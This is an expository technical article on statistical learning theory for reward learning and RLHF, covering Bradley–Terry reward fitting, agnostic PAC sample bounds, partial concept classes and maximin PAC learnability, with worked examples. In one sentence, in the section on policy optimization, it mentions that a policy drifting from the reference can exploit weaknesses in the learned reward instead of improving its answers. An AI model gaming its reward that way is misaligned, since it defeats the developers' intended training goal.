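# Acting near-optimally on a partly known reward: agnostic PAC guarantees and their limits in learning from human feedback

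## Reward learning, partial specifications and PAC guarantees

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses human judgments or behaviour to estimate a numerical measure of how good its actions are, then chooses actions that score well on that measure. Developers use this approach when nobody can write the measure down directly. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training language models to give the answers people prefer.

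The information people supply almost never determines the reward completely. This is a partial specification, which narrows the reward to a set of candidates called the consistent set. Statistical learning theory has the most precise tools for working out when a system with only a partial specification can still act almost as well as possible, and how much data it needs, because its theorems give explicit sample sizes and failure probabilities.

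### From comparisons to a policy

A context x is the situation in which the system acts, and an action a is what it does there. For a chatbot, the context is the user's prompt and the action is a whole response. The reward r(x, a) is a number that measures how good that action is in that context. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each context, and its value is the average reward it earns. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one, both measured by the true reward. If the best policy would earn 0.9 on average and the chosen policy earns 0.7, the regret is 0.2.

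This setting has one decision per context and no long-run consequences. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that many RLHF methods use it.

Nobody observes r, but people can compare two responses, which is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer. The comparison provides a single bit, from which we can't tell how much better the second answer was, or whether the user liked the name or the caveat.

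To get from bits to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a to b with probability

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At a reward gap of 0 the choice is a coin flip, at a gap of 1 the better response wins 73% of the time, and at a gap of 3 it wins 95%. The developer then searches a class of candidate reward functions for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one with the highest average of ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). In practice, the candidate is a pretrained language model whose output layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. If training adjusts only that last layer, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 of these features, and LLaMA 70B has 8,192.

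The second stage optimizes a policy against the fitted reward r̂. The usual objective is

average r̂ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and π_ref is the reference policy, typically the model as it stood after training on human-written answers. A larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. Developers include this penalty because r̂ is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough can, as Liu and colleagues put it, exploit its weaknesses instead of giving better answers.

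### Three ways to know a reward only in part

The simplest reason for r̂ to be wrong is too little data, and collecting more can make this error arbitrarily small. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1, so that people choose the better one 73% of the time. The observed share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 20 comparisons and about 1 point with 2,000.

A reward is partially identified when even unlimited data leave more than one candidate in the consistent set. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor which response is best. Other ambiguities can affect which response is best. Suppose that in every comparison the accurate answer was also the one with a caveat. A reward for accuracy and a reward for caveats then fit the data equally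 well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires comparing accurate answers without caveats to inaccurate answers with caveats.

The model class can also be misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true reward. Suppose people prefer answers of moderate length, but every candidate reward is a linear function of length. As data accumulate, the fit settles on one line and its statistical uncertainty shrinks, so the developer becomes more certain of the wrong reward. If that line slopes, the highest-scoring answer is either the shortest or the longest possible. A richer class would help, but it needs more samples and may admit new candidates that the data cannot tell apart.

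These conditions are hard to tell apart. A reward model that predicts 70% of new human choices could be a perfect model of people who choose noisily or a poor model of people who choose consistently.

### Probably approximately correct

The usual guarantee for learning from finite data goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, in which Valiant (1984) asked when a machine can learn a yes-or-no concept from examples. Valiant called a class of programs learnable if a single algorithm can learn every target program in the class under every distribution of examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm must output a program that gives no false positives and misses at most 1/h of the positive cases. It must do so in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem. Later writers replaced h with two numbers, ε for the tolerated error and δ for the tolerated probability of failure, and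 called the result a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn containing a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types not yet drawn make up at most 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,920 draws. This holds whatever the proportions, because types that the sample is likely to miss are also rare in the urn. The argument fails if every marble is its own type, which is why PAC guarantees need a restricted class. It also fails if somebody swaps the urn after the sampling, which is roughly what happens when a newly optimized policy produces responses that the training data hardly contained.

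Valiant assumes that the target program lies in the class. This assumption, called realizability, rules out misspecification. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) dropped it in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*. They chose the word "agnostic" because the designer does not assume that the target has any simple description. A learner can't be expected to get close to an arbitrary target, so they measured its error against that of the best member of a fixed class. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) compare the two goals in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. A realizable learner must reach an error of at most ε, while an agnostic learner must reach an error at most ε above that of the best member of the class. If the best member errs 30% of the time and ε is 0.05, a learner that errs 35% of the time meets the agnostic guarantee.

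### The bound for a finite class

The agnostic guarantee has a short proof when the class is finite. Let F be the class, L(f) the true average loss of a candidate f, and L̂(f) its average loss on n independent samples, where each loss is between 0 and 1. The learner uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs the candidate f̂ with the smallest L̂.

For one candidate, fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample average can stray from the true one. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes, states it for any bounded variable; for losses between 0 and 1 it reads

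P(|L̂(f) − L(f)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

But the learner picks f̂ after looking, precisely because its sample loss was low, and among a thousand candidates a few will look good by luck. The union bound takes care of this. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so with t = ε/2 the chance that any member of F strays by more than ε/2 is at most 2|F| exp(−nε²/2). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

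n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|F|/δ).

With that many samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, all the sample averages lie within ε/2 of their true values at once. This is uniform convergence. Now let f* be the best member of the class. Then

L(f̂) ≤ L̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L̂(f*) + ε/2 ≤ L(f*) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence and the middle one uses the fact that f̂ has the smallest sample loss. Nothing in the argument requires f* to be any good. Kearns and colleagues run the same argument for infinite classes, and show that wherever uniform convergence holds, minimizing the sample loss is enough for agnostic learning. (The converse can fail: some classes of partly defined functions are learnable without uniform convergence.)

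With |F| = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, 2/ε² is 800 and ln(40,000) is about 10.6, so the bound is about 8,480 samples. Increasing the class to a million candidates raises the bound to about 14,000, or roughly 65% more. Precision has a larger effect. With |F| still at 1,000, halving ε to 0.025 quadruples the bound to about 33,900.

The same problem would take far fewer samples under realizability, the assumption that some candidate is perfect. The corresponding bound in Krishnamurthy is ln(|F|/δ)/ε, which gives 199 samples here. Under this assumption the learner can discard a candidate after one mistake, so a candidate with error above ε survives n samples with probability below (1 − ε)^n. An agnostic learner has to distinguish, for example, a candidate that errs 30% of the time from one that errs 35% of the time, and separating two noisy averages this way takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

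Let F be a set of 1,000 reward models, and count a loss of 1 whenever a model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. With 8,480 comparisons, the selected model's error rate will, with 95% probability, be at most five percentage points higher than that of the best model in F. The same number of comparisons is enough for the maximum-likelihood fit if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss −ln σ(gap) then ranges from about 0.31 to 1.31, an interval of length exactly 1. For rewards between 0 and B, the interval has length B, and the required sample size grows by a factor of B².

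These results consider only the number of samples, but computation can be the harder obstacle. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find a near-best conjunction (an "and" of simple yes-or-no conditions) for targets from a somewhat richer class of formulas, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect. This holds even if the algorithm is given the full target formula, so finding the best simple approximation can be impractical even with a complete specification.

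### Infinite classes and the position in 2026

Most classes of interest are infinite, so ln|F| gives no useful bound. For yes-or-no predictions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d replaces it. This is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. The rules "good if longer than some threshold" have dimension 1 because they can label any one answer either way but can never label a short answer good and a longer one bad. Hanneke and colleagues give a bound of a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n) on how far the error of ERM exceeds the lowest error in the class. The sample size needed to keep this excess below ε is therefore of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

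A reward model with d fixed features ranks two responses by the sign of a weighted sum of their feature differences, and such rules have VC dimension d. Up to a constant factor, agnostic PAC learning then needs d/ε² comparisons, which is about 3.3 million for the 8,192 features of LLaMA 70B and ε = 0.05.

That is a worst-case figure. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, recall the classical result that the worst-case excess error shrinks like 1/√n if the VC dimension is finite, and that no learner can drive the excess error to zero uniformly over all distributions if it is infinite. They then show that the error can shrink much faster for any single fixed distribution. A finite class allows exponentially fast learning, but the constants depend on the distribution, so a developer who does not know the distribution cannot use them to calculate a sample size.

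ERM has the best possible worst-case rate when the best member of the class still makes many errors. When that best error L* is small, it falls slightly short: Hanneke and colleagues proved that ERM, and any other method that must output a member of the class, can lose a factor of √ln(1/L*). Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the matter in August 2026 with a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times

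√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n,

which matches the known lower bound, up to constants, at every value of L*. The constant in their theorem is 7 × 10⁸, so the result fixes the rate and is no guide to how much data to buy. It also needs a bounded VC dimension. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) deals with classes that are simple only relative to the distribution of inputs, and proves the existence of a learner suited to them.

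The 1/ε² in these bounds can come from noisy labels or from a misspecified class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, isolate misspecification by assuming that a fixed function, possibly outside the class, produces every label without noise. If any two members of the class disagree on at most K inputs, then for a fixed VC dimension about K^(1/3)/ε samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. If no such limit K exists, the 1/ε² dependence remains even without noise. The improvement over 1/ε² also depends on noiseless labels, and choices under the Bradley–Terry model are noisy by definition.

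### Two rewards that fit equally well

These bounds all concern how well a candidate predicts data from the same source as the training data. They do not address partial identification, since several candidates can predict such data equally well while recommending opposite actions.

A simple example has one context, two actions, A and B, and two rewards in the consistent set. The first reward gives A and B the values (1, 0), and the second gives them (0, 1). People have compared many other responses but have never compared A or B with anything, so both rewards give every recorded choice the same probability. A learner that returns (1, 0) therefore satisfies the agnostic guarantee with no excess loss, but if the true reward is (0, 1), the policy that follows the learned reward has a regret of 1.

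Randomizing between A and B can reduce the worst-case regret from 1 to 0.5, but no further. A policy that plays A with probability p earns p under (1, 0) and 1 − p under (0, 1). The best possible value is 1 in both cases, so the regrets are 1 − p and p. Because they sum to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, which a fair coin flip achieves. More data of the existing kind would not help, but a small number of direct comparisons between A and B would. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer A to B 73% of the time if the true reward is (1, 0) and 27% of the time if it is (0, 1). By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority among 35 such comparisons therefore favors the better option with at least 95% probability.

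Without those comparisons, a learner could aim for either of two guarantees. Near-optimality under every consistent reward means regret of at most ε whichever candidate is true. In the example, no policy can achieve this for any ε below 0.5. Near-maximin performance means coming within ε of the maximin value, the highest value a policy can secure in the worst case over the consistent set. In the example, the maximin value is 0.5 and the coin flip attains it exactly, even though its regret is half the reward range. Learning theorists have defined a PAC version of the maximin guarantee, called maximin PAC learnability.

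Near-optimality under every consistent reward is a stronger condition than a near-maximin worst case. A policy within ε of the best under each candidate reward earns at least as much as the maximin policy minus ε under that candidate, so its worst case is within ε of the maximin value. The coin flip shows that the converse is false, and it can remain false when a safe option is available. If we add an action C worth 0.6 under both rewards, the maximin policy always plays C. Its worst case rises to 0.6, but its regret is still 0.4 whichever reward is true.

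The maximin guarantee has a further weakness when the data are comparisons. Adding 10 to both entries of the second reward gives (10, 11). Comparisons between responses to this prompt cannot detect the change, and every policy's regret stays the same. But (1, 0) is now the worst case for every policy, so the maximin policy always plays A and has a regret of 1 if the other reward is true. If the consistent set contains every such shift, the worst-case reward is unbounded below and the maximin value is undefined. A maximin guarantee from comparison data therefore requires choosing a zero point first, for instance by measuring each reward relative to the reference policy's expected reward under it.

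## Labels that cover only part of the inputs: partial concept classes

A rule can be a partial specification even if it is perfectly clear about the cases it covers. A content guideline might prohibit instructions for building a bomb and permit recipes for bread, with no entry for home-made fireworks. Learning theorists model such a rule as a partial concept, a function

h: X → {−1, +1, ★},

where X is the set of possible inputs, −1 and +1 stand for no and yes, and ★ marks the inputs on which the rule is undefined. A total concept never takes the value ★. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, worked out when a learner can match the best member of a class H of such functions.

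The VC dimension carries over with one change: only label patterns made up entirely of −1 and +1 count.

The labels in the data are always −1 or +1, so a concept's output counts as an error wherever it is undefined (★). Suppose the best concept is undefined on 20% of the data and wrong on 5% of the rest. Its error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, so an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may have an error of up to 0.29.

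The lowest error of any concept in H can be too weak a benchmark. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all labelled −1, and H contains every concept that assigns −1 to finitely many numbers and ★ to the rest. Every concept then has an error of 1, so a predictor that always answers +1, and is always wrong, does as well as the best of them. Yet for any finite sample, some concept in H fits it perfectly. Alon and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the smallest error that members of H achieve on a sample, averaged over samples and taken to the limit of large ones, which is 0 in this example.

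### Linear rules with a margin

The earlier reward model ranks two responses by a weighted sum of d feature differences. The weight vector is scaled to length 1, and the vectors of feature differences to length at most 1. A rule with margin γ outputs +1 if the weighted sum is at least γ, −1 if it is at most −γ, and ★ in between, where the two responses are nearly tied.

These rules have VC dimension d without a margin. Alon and colleagues show that with a margin γ, the VC dimension is of order 1/γ², regardless of the number of features. *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem* (Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi, 2026) gives an explicit upper bound of 8/δ² + 2, where δ = 2γ is the full width of the gap.

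Their proof starts with 2n inputs on which the class produces every pattern, grouped into n pairs. In each pair, a coin flip gives one input a plus sign and the other a minus sign. The signed sum of the inputs is then a sum of n randomly signed difference vectors, each of length at most 2, so at least one outcome of the flips gives a sum of length at most 2√n. For that outcome, some rule in the class labels the plus inputs +1 and the minus inputs −1. Along that rule's weight vector, every plus input lies at least δ above every minus input, so the signed sum has length at least nδ. Hence nδ ≤ 2√n, which gives the bound 2n ≤ 8/δ², regardless of the number of features.

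For γ = 0.1, the cap is 202, whether the model has 8,192 features, as LLaMA 70B does, or a million. At ε = 0.05, the agnostic sample size for LLaMA 70B falls from about 3.3 million comparisons to about 81,000, up to a constant factor.

The cap helps only when the margin is wide. At γ = 0.01 it is 20,002, which is worse than the bound from counting features. Near-ties also count as errors, so if 30% of the comparisons fall inside the gap of every rule, the best rule has an error of at least 30% and the guarantee is of little use.

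### Learnable classes on which empirical risk minimization fails

Alon and colleagues proved that partial classes, like total ones, are PAC learnable exactly when their VC dimension is finite, and that the same holds for agnostic learning. But the proof for total classes relies on uniform convergence and ERM, which can both fail for partial classes.

For example, a class H on 1,000 inputs could contain one concept for each set of 500 inputs. Each concept labels the inputs in its set −1 and leaves the others undefined. No concept ever outputs +1, so the VC dimension of H is 0, and a predictor that always outputs −1 learns the class without any data.

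But that predictor is not in H, so an ERM learner restricted to H cannot output it. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from the target's 500 inputs and the sample contains 100 distinct ones. To output a member of H, the learner must pick another 400 inputs from the remaining 900, of which 400 belong to the target. A random pick includes about 178 of those 400 and misses 222, so the chosen concept has an error of 44% on the data distribution and 0% on the sample. The problem grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so every learner that must output a member of the class fails on an infinite version of it.

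### Why filling in the gaps can backfire

Replacing every ★ with −1 solves this example because it turns all the concepts into one function. The general strategy is to extend each partial concept to a total one and run ERM on the extended class, which Alon and colleagues call a disambiguation. They proved that this strategy can fail, because there is a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every disambiguation has infinite VC dimension.

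The proof turns a graph into a partial class. A graph is a set of vertices, some of them joined by edges. Divide its edges into n pieces, where piece i consists of all the edges between a group of vertices L_i and another group R_i, and every edge of the graph belongs to exactly one piece. Each piece becomes an input and each vertex becomes a concept. The concept's label on input i is −1 if its vertex is in L_i, +1 if it is in R_i, and ★ if it is in neither. Four vertices that are all joined to each other give, for example:

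| Concept | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | ★ | ★ |
| B | +1 | −1 | ★ |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Two joined vertices have opposite labels on the input that contains their edge, so no total function can extend both. A disambiguation therefore needs at least as many functions as the minimum number of colors needed to give joined vertices different colors, which is four for this graph.

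The VC dimension is still 1. To produce every pattern on inputs i and j, the class would need a vertex u with labels (−1, −1) and a vertex v with labels (+1, +1). The edge between u and v would then belong to two pieces, which the construction rules out.

Four functions on three inputs pose no problem, but researchers in communication complexity had found graphs with n pieces that need n^((log n)^(1−o(1))) colors, where the o(1) term vanishes as n grows. This exponent grows without limit, while a total class of VC dimension d has at most about n^d members on n inputs, so no fixed d is large enough for every n.

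*Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) later showed the same failure for a class that is even easier to learn. A learner can make a bounded number of mistakes on this class even when an adversary chooses the inputs, yet no disambiguation of the class is PAC learnable.

These classes are artificial, and it is less clear how often the problem arises in natural ones. Alon and colleagues could not determine whether linear rules with a margin have a disambiguation whose VC dimension depends only on the margin, but they thought it plausible that none exists. They also show that if the regions where the concepts are defined form a class of finite VC dimension, then replacing every ★ with −1 keeps the VC dimension finite, so ERM works, as it would for a guideline whose gaps have simple boundaries.

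Combining rules from two learnable classes can also produce a class that is not learnable. Let one class contain every concept that uses only −1 and ★, and another every concept that uses only +1 and ★. Each has VC dimension 0. If a combined rule takes whichever label is available, the combined class can produce any labelling, so it cannot be learned from finite data when X is infinite.

### Learners that label one input at a time

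A method that does work labels one new input at a time, using only that input and the n labelled examples, instead of choosing a rule for all of X. The patterns of −1 and +1 that H allows on these n + 1 inputs form a finite total class with VC dimension at most d. An algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth designed for total classes can then label the new input with an average error of at most d/(n + 1), provided the data fit the class. For the margin rules with d = 202, 4,039 examples are enough for an average error of at most 5%.

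The algorithm uses the whole training set for every new input, as nearest-neighbor methods do, so the predictor it implicitly defines can become more complex as the data grow. For some classes, this growth in complexity is unavoidable. Alon and colleagues proved that any learner that outputs total functions for the graph-based class must draw them from a set of infinite VC dimension.

To handle data that no concept fits, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, give a three-step reduction, which they adapt to partial classes:

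1. Draw a batch of unlabelled inputs and a separate labelled sample.
2. Run a learner for the realizable case on every labelling of the batch that the class allows.
3. Keep the resulting predictor with the lowest error on the labelled sample.

One of the labellings in step 2 comes from the best concept, so the list very probably contains a close approximation of that concept. The list is finite and does not depend on the labelled sample, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are enough for step 3, as they are for a finite class. The argument does not require uniform convergence over H.

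### The optimal sample size

In 2021 there was still a gap between the best bounds for agnostic learning. Alon and colleagues showed that every learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² samples, but their own learner multiplied the d term by log²(d/ε). For d = 202 and ε = 0.05 that factor is about 69. In November 2026, Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, removed it. The optimal sample size is

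(d + log(1/δ))/ε², up to a constant factor,

which is the same as for total classes. OpenAI's model ChatGPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of the paper in mid-October.

Zou's learner starts from a forecast for a single input x. Let N(T) be the smallest number of errors that any concept in H makes on a labelled set T. The learner adds x to the training set, once with the label −1 and once with +1, and computes

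N(with x labelled −1) − N(with x labelled +1).

The result is −1, 0 or +1, and a positive value means that H fits +1 more easily. The learner averages this result over corrupted copies of the training set. To make each copy, it draws a rate β uniformly between 0 and 1/2 and flips each training label with probability β.

The flips make the error of the forecasts computable. Consider the average of N over corrupted copies of a full sample, as a function of β. Its rate of change is the sum of the effects of flipping each label, and those effects are the differences that the forecasts average. Adding them up from β = 0 to β = 1/2 links the real labels to pure coin flips. If each of n examples is held out in turn, the result is

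average loss on the held-out examples = lowest error of any concept on the sample + R/2.

R measures how well H can fit coin-flip labels, where ★ again counts as a miss. The main technical step in Zou's paper is proving that R is at most a constant times √(d/n).

For each input, the learner then computes forecasts from the first 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 examples and averages them into a score between −1 and +1. It uses a second set of n examples to choose the cutoff above which it answers +1. Rules of the form "score above a cutoff" have VC dimension 1, so uniform convergence applies to choosing the cutoff.

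It still does not cover H. In the class with 500 defined inputs out of 1,000, R is at most 0, but a concept can have an error of 0% on the sample and 44% on the distribution. For total classes, a small R implies uniform convergence because reversing the coin-flip labels turns misses into hits. This argument fails for partial classes because a ★ is still a miss after the labels are reversed.

The result concerns sample size, not computing time. Calculating one forecast exactly means going through every possible pattern of flips, and the number of patterns doubles with each additional example. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) gives a faster method for data that fit the class. The method needs only a subroutine that checks whether any concept in H agrees with a given set of labels, and it calls that subroutine a polynomial number of times. But its sample size grows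 roughly like d³, which for d = 202 is about 8 million before constants and logarithms.

### Inputs the rule does not cover

All these guarantees average over the distribution that produced the data. If the data fit the class, the target rule covers every input in the data, so the guarantees don't constrain the answers on inputs it doesn't cover. They therefore give no protection if later inputs come from the uncovered region, for instance because an optimized policy has moved away from the data.

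In the agnostic case, uncovered inputs can appear in the data, but the benchmark counts them as errors. The concept with an error of 0.24 was undefined on 20% of the data. A learner could be wrong on all of that 20% and on 5% of the rest and still match the benchmark.

Zou's predictor also answers −1 or +1 on every input, never ★, so its output doesn't show which inputs the rule doesn't cover. The constant predictor that learned the 1,000-input class perfectly has the same defect. If −1 means "refuse", it refuses both the 500 requests that the rule prohibits and the 500 that the rule does not mention.

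## Choosing well against every consistent model: maximin PAC learnability

Even when the data fit several models, a learner can aim for a near-maximin policy, one whose worst-case performance across those models is close to the best worst-case performance any policy can achieve. Russell (2020), in *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies*, worked out when a finite sample is enough to find such a policy.

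The work comes from econometrics, where a policy might be a change in the rules for joining a job-training program. Economists call the problem uncertainty when the only obstacle is a finite sample, and ambiguity when there is partial identification. The review *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) traces this distinction to a 2000 paper by Charles Manski. Russell's guarantee handles uncertainty as PAC learning does, by requiring a high probability of success over samples, and handles ambiguity by taking the worst case.

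### The lower envelope

The learner sees n independent samples from an unknown distribution P and picks a policy γ from a set Γ. The value of γ also depends on a state s, which describes everything relevant that the samples do not show. In the training example, the data show what a person earned with the program or without it, but never both, so the state describes the missing earnings.

Let S be the set of states that the model allows and that fit P, and let I(γ, s) be the average outcome of policy γ in state s. The lower envelope is

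I_low(γ) = the minimum of I(γ, s) over all s in S.

If S contains the true state, γ earns at least I_low(γ). The maximin value is the maximum of the lower envelope. A learner that knew P could calculate it directly. A learner with only a sample has to estimate the average outcomes and, in many models, the set S as well, because P determines which states are consistent.

### What the guarantee promises

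Russell calls Γ policy agnostic maximin PAC (PAMPAC) learnable if, for every tolerance c > 0 and every confidence level κ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size N with the following property. For every n ≥ N there is a decision rule d, which turns n samples into a policy, such that for every distribution P

Prob[ I_low(d(samples)) ≥ max over γ of I_low(γ) − c ] ≥ κ.

The tolerance c corresponds to ε in an ordinary PAC guarantee, and κ corresponds to 1 − δ. Since the condition covers every c and κ, the learner must get arbitrarily close to the maximin value with arbitrarily high probability, given enough data. N comes before P in the definition, so one sample size must be enough for all distributions. The rule d also comes before P, because a learner that does not know P must use the same rule whatever P is. The rule may depend on n, c and κ.

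The probability is only over the draw of the samples. States have no probabilities, and the chosen policy's score is its minimum over S. The inequality compares the chosen policy in its worst state with the maximin policy in its worst state, and these two states may differ. It therefore does not bound regret in the actual state.

The guarantee makes no assumptions about P, but it does assume that the true state lies in S. If the true state lies outside S, the chosen policy can earn less than its lower envelope.

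### Three chatbots with unmeasured harmlessness

Suppose a developer must deploy one of three chatbots, A, B or C. The reward is half accuracy and half harmlessness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Graders have scored accuracy, but the developer can only put limits on harmlessness, which nobody has measured. Any combination of values within those limits is possible.

| Chatbot | Accuracy | Harmlessness | Reward | Largest possible regret |
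|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.45 |

The state here is the list of three harmlessness values. The lower ends of the reward ranges form the lower envelope, which is highest at B, so B is the maximin choice and the maximin value is 0.55.

The developer has to estimate the accuracies from graded answers, each marked right or wrong. If every estimated worst-case reward is within 0.025 of the true one, the chatbot with the highest estimate has a true worst-case reward within 0.05 of the maximin value. Accuracy counts for half of the reward, so each accuracy estimate can be off by up to 0.05. With n graded answers per chatbot, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that the probability that any of the three estimates is off by more than 0.05 is at most 6 exp(−2n ×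 0.05²), which falls below 5% at n = 958.

B may still be the wrong choice. If A's harmlessness is 1 and B's is 0.4, A earns 0.95 and B earns 0.55, so choosing B has a regret of 0.40. Another million accuracy grades would not rule this out, but harmlessness tests would help quickly. With 185 harmlessness scores for A, the developer could estimate its average harmlessness to within 0.1 with 95% probability, and hence its reward to within about 0.05. Even a proof that A's harmlessness is at least 0.2 would be enough to raise A's worst case to B's.

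### Estimating the worst case from a sample

The developer's method follows what Russell calls the ε-maximin empirical rule. The learner computes the lower envelope with the sample in place of P, then chooses any policy whose value on that envelope is within ε of the maximum. The rule allows a gap of ε because an infinite set of policies may have no exact maximum. It works for the same reason empirical risk minimization does, provided that the estimated envelope is close to the true one for all policies at once.

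In the chatbot example the limits on harmlessness are fixed in advance, but in Russell's models they can depend on the data, through conditions that require certain averages to be at most 0. Sample averages differ slightly from the true averages, so a parameter θ that violates a condition may appear to satisfy it. If the worst-case value drops sharply just outside the consistent set, a tiny error in the averages can cause a large error in the lower envelope.

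An error-bound assumption rules this out. Let t be the distance from θ to the set of consistent parameters. For some positive constants C₁ and δ, and some C₂ ≥ 0:

- θ must violate at least one condition by at least C₁t, or by at least C₁δ if t is greater than δ.
- When t is at most δ, the worst-case value at θ must be no more than C₂t below the worst case over the consistent parameters.

The learner can then replace the strict conditions with a penalty. It searches over all θ for the worst case, adding μ times the violation to the value. Up to distance δ, moving a distance t outside the consistent set lowers the value by at most C₂t and adds a penalty of at least μC₁t, so the move gains nothing if μ ≥ C₂/C₁. Beyond distance δ, the value can drop by at most its full range, and the penalty is at least μC₁δ, so the move gains nothing if μ is at least the range divided by C₁δ. With a finite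 μ, the lower envelope depends on P only through ordinary averages, which the learner can estimate from a sample.

The assumption holds in Russell's program example with C₁ = C₂ = 1. It can fail in models of yes-or-no choices, such as firms deciding whether to enter a market. These models predict a yes when an index passes a cutoff that depends on a hidden variable, and a tiny change in θ can abruptly change the possible share of yeses. Limiting how much probability the hidden variable has near the cutoff restores the assumption.

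### The entropy growth condition

The averages also have to converge for all parameters and policies at once. Let H be the class of functions that the learner averages. On n data points, each function produces a list of n numbers. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover all these lists, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. The entropy growth condition requires that, for every r and for the worst choice of points,

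log(covering number) = o(n),

meaning that the logarithm divided by n goes to 0 as n grows. A finite class satisfies this because its covering number never exceeds its size, and so does a class of yes-or-no functions with finite VC dimension. A class that can produce every pattern of yes and no on n points fails, because the number of small balls it needs grows exponentially with n.

Russell's Theorem 4.1 states that every policy set is PAMPAC learnable if outcomes are bounded, the error-bound assumption holds and H satisfies the entropy growth condition. The policy set can be arbitrary because policies affect the value only through functions in H, so the condition on H already limits how complicated their effects can be.

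The theorem also gives a rate. For a fixed c, the probability of falling short of the maximin value by c or more is at most of order

√(max(1, log covering number) / n).

This rate applies to the probability of a shortfall of at least c, not to the size of the shortfall. The proof first bounds the average shortfall by four times the expected Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well functions in H can match n random coin flips. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches c with probability at most m/c. For example, if the average shortfall is at most 0.01, the chance of a shortfall of 0.05 or more is at most 20%. If the rate is 1/√n, quadrupling the number of samples cuts this bound to 10%.

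That is a slow improvement. For the three chatbots, Hoeffding's inequality gives a much stronger bound on the failure probability, which falls from 5% to about 3 in 100 million when the number of graded answers per chatbot rises from 958 to 3,832. The theorem is more useful for showing that learning is possible in large classes than for choosing a sample size.

To show where learnability might fail, Russell considers an outcome that equals 1 when

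sin(z/θ) ≥ U,

where z is an observed number between −1 and 1, θ is an unknown parameter in the same range, and U is hidden. A policy may replace each z with any other number between −1 and 1, and the aim is to make the outcome 1 as often as possible. As θ approaches 0, the sine wave oscillates faster without limit. For suitably placed points, some θ produces any pattern of positive and negative values, however many points there are, so no finite sample pins down the wave. Russell says only that learnability "may" fail. The entropy growth condition is sufficient for learnability, and violating it does not prove that learning is impossible.

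### Bounds computed after seeing the data

PAMPAC learnability is a promise about samples that the learner has yet to draw. A developer who already has a sample would rather know how good the chosen policy is. Russell also bounds the shortfall of the ε-maximin empirical rule using the sample itself. With probability at least κ, it is at most

4R + 6B√(2 ln(1/(1 − κ))/n) + 5ε,

where R is the Rademacher complexity, computed from the data and simulated coin flips, and B is an upper limit on the absolute value of the functions in H. (The published formula has ln(2/(2 − κ)) instead of ln(1/(1 − κ)). That term stays below 0.7 even as κ approaches 1, so it can't be right, and the concentration inequality in the proof gives the larger term.)

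The bound holds without the entropy growth condition. If H is too rich to learn, R stays large, and the developer can see that the guarantee is weak. The bound is also conservative. With B = 1 and κ = 0.95, reducing the middle term alone to 0.05 takes about 86,000 samples.

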